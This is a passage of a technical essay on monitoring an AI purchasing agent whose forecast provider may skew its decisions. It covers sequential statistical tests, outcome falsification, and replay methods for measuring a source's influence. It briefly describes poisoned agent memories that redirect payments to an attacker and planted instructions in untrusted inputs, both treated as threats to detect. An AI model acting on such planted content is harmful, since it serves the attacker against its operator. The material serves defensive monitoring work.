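The test can also miss a change. If a provider swapped its forecasts for ten dangerous days with those for ten safe ones, the month would contain the same set of numbers, but the agent would buy backup power on the wrong days. The daily gaps between the provider's forecasts and a good reference would grow in both directions, while their average stayed the same. A CUSUM of the average gap could miss this too, so the operator should also track how much the gap varies from day to day.

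Combining the reference with the probes narrows down the cause of a rise:

| What happened | Provider's average | Reference average | Answers to probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A power station closed, and both sources know | 0.25 | 0.25 | Same |
| The provider now adds 0.15 to every answer | 0.25 | 0.10 | Higher |
| A false report of a closure reached only the provider | 0.25 | 0.10 | Same |
| A power station closed, and only the provider knows | 0.25 | 0.10 | Same |

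A test of the provider's forecasts alone would raise the same alarm in all four cases. The reference removes the first case, and the probes identify the second unless the provider recognises them as probes. The last two look identical in this data, so collecting more days of it won't separate them. The operator has to find out whether the power station really closed, for instance from the grid operator's outage notices.

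## Testing forecasts against outcomes as they arrive

If the provider forecasts 0.25 while the reference forecast stays at 0.10, the frequency of spikes will eventually show which is closer to the truth. The operator gets a new outcome every day and wants to act as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this, because it is valid only if the operator fixes the number of days in advance and looks at the result once.

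### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is run once, on a chosen day. An operator who tests every month risks a false alarm each time, and a single one is enough to accuse an honest provider. Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated two equally good forecasters over 600 forecasts. When they could stop early after 150, 300 or 450 forecasts, a standard test at the 5% level declared a difference 12% of the time. An operator who kept testing indefinitely would be certain to get a false alarm eventually.

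With daily checks, the CUSUM raises false alarms at a known average rate, while an *e-process* limits the chance of ever raising one.

### A bet against the provider

An e-process measures evidence by the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets against the provider at the provider's own odds. If the provider says 0.20, a ticket that pays $1 after a spike should cost $0.20, and a ticket that pays $1 after a quiet day should cost $0.80. The gambler has $1 and thinks the true chance is 0.15. She spends 15 cents on spike tickets, which buys three-quarters of a ticket, and 85 cents on quiet-day tickets, which buys 1.0625 tickets. She therefore ends the day with:

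- after a spike: 0.15 / 0.20 = $0.75
- after a quiet day: 0.85 / 0.80 = $1.0625

The next evening she bets everything again in the same way, so each day multiplies her money by 0.75 or 1.0625.

If the provider is right, her average result is 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 1.0625 = 1, so she neither gains nor loses on average. If the true chance is above 0.20, she loses on average. Her money therefore serves as a test of the claim that the provider never overstates the risk. This claim is the *null hypothesis*, the one a test looks for evidence against.

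Suppose she plans to stop as soon as she has $20. Under the null hypothesis, she can't average more than $1 under any stopping plan. If she reached $20 more than 5% of the time, those wins alone would push her average above $1. So **under the null hypothesis, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%**, however often the operator checks. Jean Ville published this bound in 1939. In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2023) use the same property to define an e-process, which starts at one, never goes below zero, and under the null hypothesis averages at most one whenever the observer chooses to stop.

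The bound holds even if the days aren't independent, as long as each forecast doesn't overstate the risk given what anyone could know that evening. A week-long cold spell can bring several spikes in a row, but an honest next-day forecast already allows for the cold, so the operator needs no correction like the one for correlated gaps.

### How long the evidence takes

If the true chance really is 0.15, the logarithm of the gambler's money grows by this much on an average day:

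0.15 × ln 0.75 + 0.85 × ln 1.0625 = 0.0084

The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.00, so at this rate she needs about 360 days. Henzi and Ziegel prove that no other valid bet against this null hypothesis grows faster on average when the true chance is 0.15.

The same calculation gives the times for other biases:

| Provider says | True chance | Factor after a spike | Factor after no spike | Outcomes needed to reach 20 |
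|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 41 |
| 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 1.23 | 55 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 360 |
| 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.88 | 1.03 | 1,480 |
| 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.75 | 1.005 | 4,300 |

Luck moves these times a great deal. If the provider says 0.20 every day for a year, the gambler's money at the end of it depends on the number of spikes:

| Spikes in 365 days | Gambler's money |
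|---|---|
| 45 | $635 |
| 55 | $19.50 |
| 64 | $0.85 |
| 73 | $0.04 |

A fixed test of the smaller bias, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, needs about 370 days. The gambler's figure of 360 days assumes that her money grows at the average rate. She has roughly an even chance of reaching $20 within 280 days, but needs more than 500 days for an 80% chance. She often finishes sooner than the fixed test, but takes longer when she is unlucky. Henzi and Ziegel also found in simulations that the ordinary test, used once, detected real differences more often than the e-process did.

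The last row of the first table has the same proportional bias as the third row, but for an event a tenth as common. Detecting it takes twelve times as many outcomes, or nearly twelve years of daily forecasts. Slow outcomes also delay detection. If the 0.20 forecasts resolved only once a quarter, collecting 360 outcomes would take 90 years.

Selective shading also takes a long time to detect from outcomes. The seller of backup power who raises 44 forecasts a year from an average of 0.175 to exactly 0.20 produces only 44 informative outcomes in that time, so collecting 1,480 would take about 34 years. For biases of this size, outcomes can't replace the daily comparison with a reference forecast, although they are the only direct check on whether the forecasts are true.

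### Bad guesses and late changes

The gambler had to guess the true chance of a spike, and a bad guess can make the test fail. If she bets as if the chance were 0.10 when it is really 0.15, she is right that the provider overstates the risk, but she bets so heavily on quiet days that the spikes cost her about three-quarters of her money in a typical year.

She can protect herself by dividing the first dollar among several guesses, because an average of e-processes is also an e-process. With five guesses, her total is never less than a fifth of what she would have made by betting everything on the best one, so splitting the dollar adds at most about 190 days to the wait for an alarm in this example. She can also revise her guess as outcomes arrive, by any method, but the 5% limit on false alarms still holds only if she fixes each day's bet before the outcome.

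A provider that turns bad after a long honest period takes longer to catch, because the gambler has lost most of her money by then. If its forecasts of 0.20 are right for the first year, she will typically have about four cents left. If the true chance then falls to 0.15 while the forecasts stay at 0.20, she needs about 750 days to get from four cents to $20. A CUSUM avoids this problem because its total can't fall below zero. The gambler can get some of the same benefit by setting aside half of her first dollar for a year. That half has to grow fortyfold to reach $20, which takes about 440 days from the change.

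Evidence can also rise and then fall if the provider's bias disappears or reverses. The operator should therefore raise the alarm when the money first reaches $20, record the date, and let the alarm stand even if the money later falls.

### Comparing two forecasters

The operator may also want to know whether the provider is worse than a rival or the reference forecast. Henzi and Ziegel extend the bet to this question. Suppose the provider forecasts a 0.25 chance of a spike and the reference forecast is 0.13. The provider has the better expected Brier score if the true chance is above the midpoint, 0.19, and the reference does if it is below, so the gambler bets against 0.19. In their study of rain forecasts, Henzi and Ziegel set the gambler's probability three-quarters of the way from the established forecaster's number to the challenger's, which here gives 0.16. A spike then multiplies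 her money by 0.16 / 0.19 = 0.84, and a quiet day multiplies it by 0.84 / 0.81 = 1.04.

The null hypothesis is that the reference is *never better*, meaning that on every day the provider's forecast is at least as good in expectation. If the gambler wins enough money, this therefore shows only that the reference was better on some days. Choe and Ramdas give the example of a forecaster who is much worse from Monday to Saturday and slightly better on Sundays. A powerful test will correctly reject the hypothesis that this forecaster is never better, but nobody should switch to a forecaster who is worse overall.

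Choe and Ramdas test the claim that the reference is *not better on average*. Let *d* be the provider's Brier score for a day minus the reference's, so that a positive *d* favours the reference. After *t* days, the evidence is:

*E*ₜ = exp(*λ* × (sum of the *d*'s) − *ψ*(*λ*) × *V*ₜ), where *ψ*(*λ*) = (−ln(1 − *cλ*) − *cλ*) / *c*²

Here *λ* is the size of the bet, which must be less than 1/*c*. The constant *c* is twice the largest absolute value *d* could take. *V*ₜ adds up the squared differences between each *d* and the average of the earlier ones. The evidence grows when the reference keeps scoring better, and the second term reduces it when the daily differences are erratic.

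The two null hypotheses can lead to different conclusions on the same data. Choe and Ramdas compared two ways of correcting rain forecasts at Frankfurt airport, using 1,809 next-day forecasts. The evidence against "never better" was above 100, while the evidence against "not better on average" was 1.3, which is almost none.

The average matters to an operator deciding which provider to pay, but the "never better" test is more useful for finding a provider that lies on a few valuable days. A rejection in this test doesn't prove that the provider lied, because the reference may have used more information on certain evenings.

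Comparisons also need more outcomes than a test of one provider. Suppose the provider says 0.20 every day, and a rival correctly says 0.15. Even with the best choice of bet, the times at the average rate of growth are:

| Claim under test | Outcomes needed to reach 20 |
|---|---|
| The provider never overstates the risk | 360 |
| The rival is never better | 1,330 |
| The rival is not better on average | 4,000 |
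| The same, if the two forecasts can't differ by more than 0.05 | 1,500 |

The second test is slower than the first because the gambler has to distinguish 0.15 from the midpoint, 0.175, rather than from 0.20. The third test allows for Brier scores that differ by as much as 1 in a day. The fourth needs fewer outcomes because a smaller known maximum difference permits larger bets.

With enough data, the method can detect very small differences in accuracy. Choe and Ramdas compared the website FiveThirtyEight's win probabilities for 25,165 American baseball games from 2010 to 2019 with those implied by betting odds. The betting odds had a better Brier score on average, by between 0.0006 and 0.0027, and the evidence reached 2,979. Someone who makes one forecast a day would need 69 years to collect as many outcomes.

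### Delayed outcomes

The factory learns each day's outcome before it places the next bet. If the provider instead forecast a week ahead, it would issue six more forecasts before the first outcome arrived. The gambler couldn't reinvest money from bets that weren't yet settled, so the simple daily multiplication would fail.

Henzi and Ziegel solve this by running seven separate bets. The first uses the forecasts from days 1, 8, 15 and so on, and the second uses those from days 2, 9, 16 and so on, so each bet's last outcome is known before its next stake. The operator averages the seven amounts. This average may still fall after the operator stops, because up to six outcomes are pending. Henzi and Ziegel therefore raise the limit to allow for the worst possible pending outcomes. In the running example, a spike would multiply a bet by 0.75, so the limit becomes 20 / 0.75, or about 27.

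The first rule can be very conservative when a single outcome could wipe out nearly all of a stake, so *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, by Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), uses another. It averages the highest amounts the separate bets have each reached so far, and multiplies the limit by *e* × ln *h*, where *e* is about 2.718 and *h* is the number of bets. With seven bets, the limit rises from 20 to about 106.

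Both rules are slow because each bet gets only one outcome a week. Under the first rule, a bet that grows at the average rate needs about 390 outcomes to reach 27, which takes more than seven years. One lucky bet out of seven could raise the average sooner. If the provider also sells next-day forecasts, the operator can test those much faster, though they may come from a different model.

Delay weakens the test of averages even more. A forecaster can be worse on average and still be better on every seventh day, so Choe and Ramdas have to use the smallest of the separate amounts. In 48 comparisons of rain forecasts made two to five days ahead, the smallest amount never rose above 2.2.

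### Inflation forecasts since 1986

In August 2026 Grob and colleagues applied e-processes to forecasts of monthly inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. They built nine forecasting models and ran each one on historical data to make forecasts 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. The US test period began in 1986 and covered 470 months, while the euro area's began in 2010 and covered 175.

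These forecasts give a full range of possible inflation rates instead of a single probability. To test them, Grob and colleagues calculated where in the forecast range each outcome fell. If a model is calibrated, a tenth of outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of its range, another tenth in the next, and so on. The ranges were too narrow if too many outcomes fell at the two ends, and too wide if too many fell in the middle. The gambler in this version studies where past outcomes fell and bets that the pattern will continue. Grob and colleagues treated evidence of 100 as a clear rejection, which corresponds to a 1% chance of a false alarm.

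By comparison, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of the whole period detected no problem with one model's one-month-ahead forecasts of American inflation (p = 0.97). Yet the e-process had reached about 10,000 in the 1990s, when the model's ranges were too wide. In the early 2000s the ranges were too narrow, so the two errors largely cancelled in the full record, much as the effects of directed manipulation can cancel in a provider's average accuracy.

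The same model looked calibrated in the euro area until late 2022. The evidence against its calibration then rose from about 1 to around 10 million as inflation moved outside the ranges the model had given. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, applied to the full period, again found no problem.

Three complex models that forecast many economic series together were overconfident almost everywhere. In the United States, the evidence against them jumped to between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁶ during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. In the euro area, one of them passed the limit for three-month forecasts by mid-2021, early in the inflation surge. A central bank running the test at the time could have learned that the model's ranges were too narrow while still using them.

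The e-processes also missed some flaws in the forecasts. In the early 2000s, the evidence against the first American model fell, although its ranges were wrong, because the gambler was still betting that they were too wide. At longer horizons, the evidence against a simple forecast of no change in American inflation weakened, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave p-values between 0.001 and 0.005. Some of these p-values may be misleading, since forecasts that overlap in time aren't independent, but splitting the data into as many as twelve separate bets certainly weakened the e-process.

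Grob and colleagues conclude that the simplest models were "surprisingly well calibrated", but their results are less favorable. When forecasting one month ahead, the no-change forecast and a simple model based on past inflation both showed notable miscalibration in the United States, mostly in the 1990s, and the evidence against both rose sharply in the euro area after the pandemic. The results better support the conclusion that the elaborate models did far worse than the simple ones.

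### Splitting the test

The American results show why an operator should test separately for overstated and understated risk. A gambler who bets that the provider overstates the risk loses money when it understates the risk. If the provider overstates it in one season and understates it in another, her losses could cancel her winnings and hide both errors. Testing each season separately, as well as each direction, solves this.

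The operator should also test forecasts near the threshold separately, because errors there change what the agent does. Suppose the provider forecasts 0.20 on 100 days a year when the true chance is 0.15, and correctly forecasts 0.10 on the other 265. A gambler who bets every day that the true chance is three-quarters of the stated one gains on the 100 days but loses slightly more on the rest, so her money shrinks on average and she may never raise an alarm. If she bets only on the 0.20 forecasts, she reaches $20 in about three and a half years.

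Both pairs of researchers who compare forecasters allow such splits. Henzi and Ziegel, for example, tested warnings of heavy rain using only days when at least one forecaster gave a probability of 50% or more. The gambler doesn't bet on days outside the chosen group, so her money stays the same. The operator must be able to tell that a day belongs to the group before its outcome is known, which rules out a group like "days that turned out to be cold". Valid groups include "forecasts between 0.15 and 0.25" and "days when the provider is above 0.20 and the reference is below it".

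Every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. Two directions, two seasons and two groups of forecasts (near the threshold and far from it) make eight tests. If each used a limit of 20, the chance of at least one false alarm could approach 40%. The simplest correction multiplies the limit by the number of tests:

- 8 tests × 20 = a limit of 160 for each

Choe and Ramdas do the same when they test both directions and use a limit of 40. The correction adds less delay than it might seem to, because money that grows by a steady percentage takes much less than eight times as long to reach eight times the amount. In the example with 100 biased forecasts a year, the wait rises from three and a half years to six.

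The operator can also average the eight amounts and raise an alarm when the average reaches 20. This never takes longer than waiting for one amount to reach 160, and it is faster when several groups show moderate evidence. But the average shows only that something is wrong in at least one group. To blame a particular group, the operator still needs that group's amount to reach 160.

The limits don't have to be equal. If errors near the threshold in winter matter most, the operator can give half of the 5% allowance to the test for overstatement in that group, which sets its limit at 40, and split the other half equally among the remaining seven tests, which sets each of their limits at 280. The operator should write the groups and limits in the log before the first bet, because choosing the group that looks worst after a year of outcomes amounts to running many tests and reporting one.

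An operator with hundreds of providers might find the corrected limits too strict. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026), a monograph on choosing settings for AI models, covers an alternative that controls the expected share of alarms that are false, instead of the chance of any false alarm. That makes sense if each alarm leads only to a closer look.

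### When someone may have falsified the outcomes

These guarantees assume that the recorded outcomes are true, which the Paris temperature readings may not have been. Falsifying a few outcomes can defeat the test. If the provider forecasts 0.20 when the true probability is 0.15, replacing one quiet day with a false spike cuts the gambler's money by 29%. About nine false spikes a year would cancel her expected growth and protect the provider indefinitely. Someone could also frame an honest provider. If 73 spikes occurred in a year of correct 0.20 forecasts, recording 19 of them as quiet days would raise the evidence against the provider from 0.04 to 28.

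The operator's best protection is a record that would be hard to falsify. For the factory, that record is the price on its final bill, since a false price would lead to a wrong payment that somebody has reason to dispute. A manipulator could still trade to cause a real spike, but the factory would then pay the higher price, so the outcome should count as a spike. The operator may still want to report how the spike came about.

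When the only records come from instruments or data feeds, the operator should use two sources that different people control and run the whole test on each. If the operator accuses the provider only when both tests reach 20, the chance of a false accusation is still at most 5% as long as at least one source is honest, because the honest source's test must also reach 20. But anyone who controls one source can then block the accusation, so the operator should investigate when either test reaches 20 or when the sources disagree about an outcome.

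Dropping the disputed days would be a mistake. If a tamperer adds false spikes to one source, the disputed days were all actually quiet, and dropping them removes evidence against the provider. If the tamperer erases spikes, dropping the disputed days removes real spikes and can make an honest provider look guilty. A safer rule is to apply whichever factor is less damaging to the provider. The test for overstatement therefore counts each disputed day as a spike and multiplies the evidence by 0.75. The 5% bound then holds as long as at least one source is right on each day, even if it isn't always the same one.

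This rule favors the provider over the operator. In the running example, nine disputed days a year would stop the evidence from growing, so an operator who sees that many should find out which source is wrong before relying on the test again.

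## Measuring how much a source moves the agent's decisions

A provider can pass every test described so far and still come to control more of the agent's decisions. The probes, the CUSUM and the e-process all examine forecasts, and none of them shows whether the agent would have bought backup power without the provider. The operator could work this out from a list of forecasts if the agent only compared each forecast with 0.20. But the factory's agent also reads news and its own notes, and nobody has written down how its language model weighs them, so the operator has to measure the provider's influence by experiment.

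### Paired replay

*Paired replay* means running the agent twice on the same history, changing only one source, and comparing the decisions. Wu and colleagues paired the sessions of their stock-picking agents in this way. An operator can do the same with an agent in service if its log is complete enough to restore a past evening:

1. Draw 60 evenings at random from the quarter. Before running anything, write down which evenings they are and which direction of change would be suspicious.
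2. Restore each evening as it stood just before the decision, including the question, the news articles, the agent's notes, its model and its settings. Replace the purchasing tool with a dummy that records an order without placing it.
3. Run the agent with the provider's actual forecast.
4. Run it again with the provider's forecast removed, or with the reference forecast in its place.
5. Compare the two decisions and note the direction of any change.
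6. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with nothing altered, to find out how often identical runs disagree. Subtract that noise floor from the changes found in step 5.

In step 4, the operator should also search the restored notes for tonight's number. If the agent had already copied 0.21 into its memory, deleting the provider's message would not remove that copy.

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses paired replay to find which of an agent's stored memories changed its behaviour. It restores the agent's state just before an action and continues from there twice, once with the original memory and once with a copy from which a language model has removed the suspect content. It repeats each pair, takes a majority vote, and discards pairs in which the edit also damaged harmless content. Both runs use the same random seed, so fewer differences come from chance. *TRACER* (2026), which measures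 how much of each tool's output an agent needs to keep, averages over three such seeds.

Many operators can't control the seed. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed gives identical output each time, but that the output of company-hosted models varies even at a temperature of zero. Shah therefore includes a control that resamples the agent's decision without changing anything.

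### The noise floor

This control matters because identical runs can reach different decisions. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented compliance and data-quality cases. On average, 94–95% of the runs of a case gave its most common decision. With three runs per case, that means roughly one in ten pairs of identical runs disagreed. At that rate, replaying the factory's 60 decisions without altering anything would change about six of them.

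*CausalOdyssey* (2026) shows how easily someone could mistake variation between runs for an effect. The system ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. Each test removed one component that runs after the ranking and cannot affect it. The share of patients whose correct diagnosis ranked first still changed by up to 2.4 percentage points, because each test also reran the ranking model.

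In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) ran an unmodified financial research agent seven times on the same 18 questions. The agent met between 105 and 123 of 149 marking criteria, and between consecutive runs 15 to 28 criteria switched between pass and fail. An automatic tuning program then improved the agent's accuracy by 14 percentage points on those questions, but by only 1.5 points on nine questions it had not seen, which was within the noise. The researchers had written down their rule for judging the result before they opened the second set, so they could not change the rule afterwards to count the result as an improvement.

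Suppose that on a given evening the agent buys with probability *p* when it reads the provider's forecast and *q* when it reads the reference forecast. A run with one forecast differs from a run with the other with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two runs with the same forecast differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) for the provider's and 2*q*(1 − *q*) for the reference. Subtracting the average of these two noise floors leaves (*p* − *q*)², which is zero if the provider has no effect and one if it always reverses the decision.

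An operator who measured the noise floor only with the provider's forecast could miss a strong influence. If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0, replacing the provider changes half of the decisions, and so does an identical rerun with the provider's forecast. Subtracting one from the other gives zero, even though the agent never buys without the provider.

### Removing a source or replacing it

Removal and replacement can give opposite answers about the same evening:

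| Evening | Provider | Reference | With the provider | Provider removed | Provider replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold and still | 0.25 | 0.24 | Buy | Do not buy | Buy |
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 0.13 | Buy | Do not buy | Do not buy |
| News of a power station closing | 0.25 | 0.10 | Buy | Buy | Do not buy |

Removal measures what the agent would do if the provider gave no forecast. On the cold evening, the agent needed a forecast to justify a purchase, but any competent forecast would have been enough. Replacement measures how the agent's decision would change if it used an independent forecast instead of this provider's, which is more useful for detecting manipulation. On the third evening, the agent would have bought on the news without any forecast, but a forecast of 0.10 would have stopped it from buying.

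Removing the forecast also changes the form of the agent's input. The agent may treat a missing forecast as a malfunction and buy to be safe, in which case the operator is measuring its reaction to an outage. A placeholder such as "no forecast tonight" can provoke the same reaction. Replacing the forecast keeps the form, but the result depends on the quality of the substitute. A poor substitute will reverse many decisions that were right under the provider's forecast, so a high count of reversals is not by itself evidence against the provider.

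### Effects that pass through memory

Suppose the provider inflated its forecasts for three weeks and tonight gives an honest forecast of 0.12. The agent still buys, because the inflated forecasts led it to write in its notes that spikes have become common. Replacing tonight's 0.12 with the reference forecast of 0.11 doesn't change the decision, so replaying only this evening misses the provider's influence. If the operator instead replays the whole month with the reference forecast every evening and has the agent start its notes afresh, the agent never writes the false note and doesn't buy.

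*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) measured such delayed effects in an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. When asked for the party of Hawaii's sixth governor, the agent first found a passage that didn't give the party but named the governor, Linda Lingle, so the agent could search for her next. The researchers deleted each passage the agent had read, one at a time, and reran everything that followed. Across 23,322 deletions, a passage's usefulness on its own had almost no correlation (−0.026) with the effect of deleting it. About 36% of the passages were no help on their own, but deleting them left the agent worse off.

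The 36% is less impressive than it looks. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that two unrelated measures would have produced almost the same figure, because only 3% of passages helped on their own. Deleting a passage also slightly improved the final answer on average, so some of the apparent effects were probably noise. The governor example still shows that a test of single steps can miss a source's main effect.

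In a long replay, two runs soon diverge. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the action that a web-browsing agent had chosen and let the agent continue. One step later, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28% of the time. In a month-long replay, the factory's agent may likewise diverge and search for articles that nobody saved. The operator can restrict it to the saved articles, though this makes the replay less realistic. The operator should then compare total purchases over several replays of the month instead of matching evening with evening, and measure the noise floor with month-long runs too. The factory's purchases are too small to affect prices, so the recorded outcomes still apply.

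Both kinds of replay are worth running. If the provider accounts for 12 purchases in the single-evening replays and 17 in the whole-period replay, it influenced about five of the 17 through the agent's memory.

### Counting changes and checking their direction

Here are the factory's results for two quarters when the reference forecast replaces the provider's. A change towards buying means the agent bought with the provider's forecast but not with the reference forecast.

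| | Last quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Evenings replayed | 60 | 60 |
| Decisions changed | 18 | 30 |
| Changes between identical runs | 6 | 6 |
| Changes above the noise floor | 12 | 24 |
| Changes towards buying | 9 | 25 |
| Changes away from buying | 9 | 5 |
| Net purchases due to the provider | 0 | 20 |

The share of decisions that changed has risen from 30% to 50%. To judge whether luck could explain this, the operator divides the difference by its typical random variation, using the combined share of 40%:

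*z* = (0.50 − 0.30) / √(0.40 × 0.60 × (1/60 + 1/60)) = 2.2

Chance alone would produce a difference this large, in either direction, about once in 40 comparisons. That is weak evidence if the operator tests several sources every quarter. The test also assumes that the noise floor stayed the same. If identical runs had disagreed on 6 evenings last quarter and 18 this quarter, the provider's influence would not have grown. Estimating the floor from one extra run per evening adds uncertainty and lowers *z* to roughly 2, so it is worth doing more than one.

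The direction of the changes is much stronger evidence. If changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur about one time in 3,000. This calculation, called the *sign test*, treats the 30 changes like 30 coin tosses.

The direction of the changes is also better evidence of their cause than their number is. The number rises whenever the provider and the reference disagree more often, which happens if the provider gets better, gets worse, or just becomes more erratic. An improved provider would typically prevent some needless purchases as well as prompt some useful ones, but a seller of backup power gains only from purchases. If this quarter's 30 changes had split 15 to 15, there would have been no net increase in purchases. Instead, the provider accounts for 20 net purchases, worth $4,000 to whoever sells the backup power.

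Net purchases also need no correction for noise. When two identical runs disagree, each is equally likely to be the one that bought, so random changes cancel on average. In the notation above, the expected net count is the sum of *p* − *q* over the evenings.

An even split isn't always the right expectation. If the reference forecast is usually a little lower than the provider's, most changes will be towards buying even when both are honest. The operator should also compare the split with last quarter's, when 9 of 18 changes were towards buying. The rise from 50% to 83% gives a *z* of about 2.5, though that figure is approximate because there were so few changes.

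The operator has to choose the suspicious direction before seeing the results, as with the groups in the outcome tests. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) handles this well by having a separate model decide which tool settings a biased memory should affect, and in which direction, without showing it the memories or the user's request.

### Dividing influence among overlapping sources

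Replacing one source at a time can mislead when sources overlap. Suppose the factory's agent uses both the provider and a news service, and the operator replays 60 evenings with each combination:

| Sources available | Purchases |
|---|---|
| Neither | 4 |
| Provider only | 20 |
| News only | 16 |
| Both | 24 |

Together the two sources account for 20 purchases. Removing only the provider prevents 8 of them, and removing only the news prevents 4. Either source alone would have caused the other 8, so removing one source at a time doesn't reveal them.

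The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members, deals with this by adding the sources one at a time in every possible order. A source's value is the average of what it adds across all those orders.

- Provider added first: 20 − 4 = 16
- Provider added after the news: 24 − 16 = 8
- **Provider's Shapley value: (16 + 8) / 2 = 12**
- News added first: 16 − 4 = 12
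- News added after the provider: 24 − 20 = 4
- **News service's Shapley value: (12 + 4) / 2 = 8**

The two values add up to 20, as Shapley values always add up to the total effect. For *n* sources, the value of source *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other sources, |*S*| is the number of sources in it, and *v* is the number of purchases with that set available. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the sources in *S* come before *i*.

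Removing sources one at a time can also overstate their combined influence. If the agent buys only when the provider and the news both point to a spike, removing either one prevents every purchase, so each seems fully responsible. Shah tested this case on an artificial agent whose runs failed only if two steps both went wrong. His estimated Shapley values for the two steps were 0.44 and 0.45, which sum to 0.89, close to the true total of 0.91. The one-at-a-time effects added up to more than the true total.

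The number of replays grows quickly, since *n* sources have 2ⁿ combinations. Two sources need four sets of replays and ten need 1,024. *AgentSHAP* (2025), which computes these values for an agent's tools, therefore samples combinations at random. The operator can also reduce the number of combinations by treating all the news services as one source.

Splitting shared influence equally is a convention, and it can hide one source's dependence on another. If the news service had taken its story from the provider, all 8 shared purchases would trace back to the provider, but the Shapley value would still assign half of them to the news service. Plain removal is the better guide for deciding whether to disconnect the provider tomorrow, because it directly measures how the agent's decisions change without the provider. The Shapley value is better for tracking the agent's reliance on each source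 over several quarters.

### Cheaper ways to watch for a change

Replaying 60 evenings five times in each of two conditions takes 600 runs. An operator with many sources may want a method that needs fewer runs to identify which ones to examine.

Using only the log, the operator can fit a regression to the last 90 evenings, with the purchase (1 or 0) as the outcome and the provider's and reference forecasts as the inputs, and refit it as new evenings arrive. A coefficient of 3 on the provider's forecast means that purchases are 30 percentage points more frequent when that forecast is 0.10 higher. A lasting rise in the coefficient suggests that the agent follows the provider more closely. But if both forecasts rise on the same cold evenings, the regression can't separate their effects. The coefficient also depends on the season. In a mild quarter when every forecast is below 0.15, the agent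 never buys and the coefficient is zero, even if the agent relies entirely on the provider's forecast.

Companies that run ordinary prediction models have monitored something similar for years. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes a service that uses a method based on Shapley values to calculate how much each input contributes to a model's predictions, then compares the ranking of the inputs with their ranking in the training data. A score of 1 means the order is the same. The score can be calculated without knowing outcomes, but it can miss a rise in the provider's influence, which matters most here. If the provider was already the most important input and its share of the weight grew from 50% to 90%, the order would not change and the score would stay at 1.

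*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compares the whole distribution of contributions instead, which should catch such a shift. It found this comparison more sensitive than the other measures it tested. *FMMO* (2026) adds a simple model of the system's overall behaviour, because explanations of individual predictions can miss how inputs work together. These methods suit models with a fixed list of numerical inputs, such as a formula that combines several providers' forecasts, but would not work directly for an agent that reads text.

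For text, the usual starting point is *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024). It deletes random subsets of the passages a model has read and calculates how likely the model would be to give its original answer from what remains. It then fits a simple formula to the results, in which each passage adds or subtracts a fixed amount and most amounts are zero. In one example, 32 trials were enough for a text of 98 sentences. The paper distinguishes passages that caused an answer from passages that support it. An operator needs to know the causes, because the agent may have acted on a passage that it misread and that doesn't support its action.

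ContextCite's formula assumes that effects add up, so it can fail when sources interact. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of removing each part of a prompt, with a mathematical guarantee on the error as long as the model responds smoothly when parts of the text are gradually suppressed. The number of model evaluations depends on the accuracy required, not the prompt's length. But the method needs access to the model's internal calculations, and the paper tests it on a model with one billion parameters. Neither method would work on a hosted model that returns only text.

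Pan and colleagues took a different approach to building a monitor that needs little compute. They ran many paired replays in advance and trained a small model to predict the results, so that it can flag a dangerous memory before the agent acts. They argue that simpler measures, such as how relevant a memory looks or how much attention the agent's model gives it, don't show whether the memory causes the agent's decision. In their example, an agent booking a flight retrieves an odd-looking but harmless memory that scores high on such measures, and an ordinary-looking one that makes the agent send the payment to an attacker. Only neutralising the second changes what the agent does.

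*CausalArmor* (2026) catches planted instructions by removing parts of the input while the agent is running. It raises an alarm when an untrusted passage affects the agent's action more than the user's request does. That would not help the factory, because its owner wants an outside number to settle the decision. *LMLineage* (2026) needs even less computation because it matches sentences in the agent's output to passages in the log without running the model again. But a match shows only that the agent repeated a passage, not that it would have acted differently without it.

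None of these substitutes is reliable enough to justify accusing a provider. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, labelled the main cause of the agent's behaviour in more than 1,300 recorded runs and tried two standard methods of finding it. The methods' performance varied substantially between kinds of run. A change in one of these substitutes is best treated as a reason to run the full replay.

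### Why not ask the agent?

The easiest method is to read the reasons the agent gives. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, for every model tested, the model's explanation of one decision helped others predict its decisions in similar cases. But even for the best models, this corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions, and some explanations were seriously misleading.

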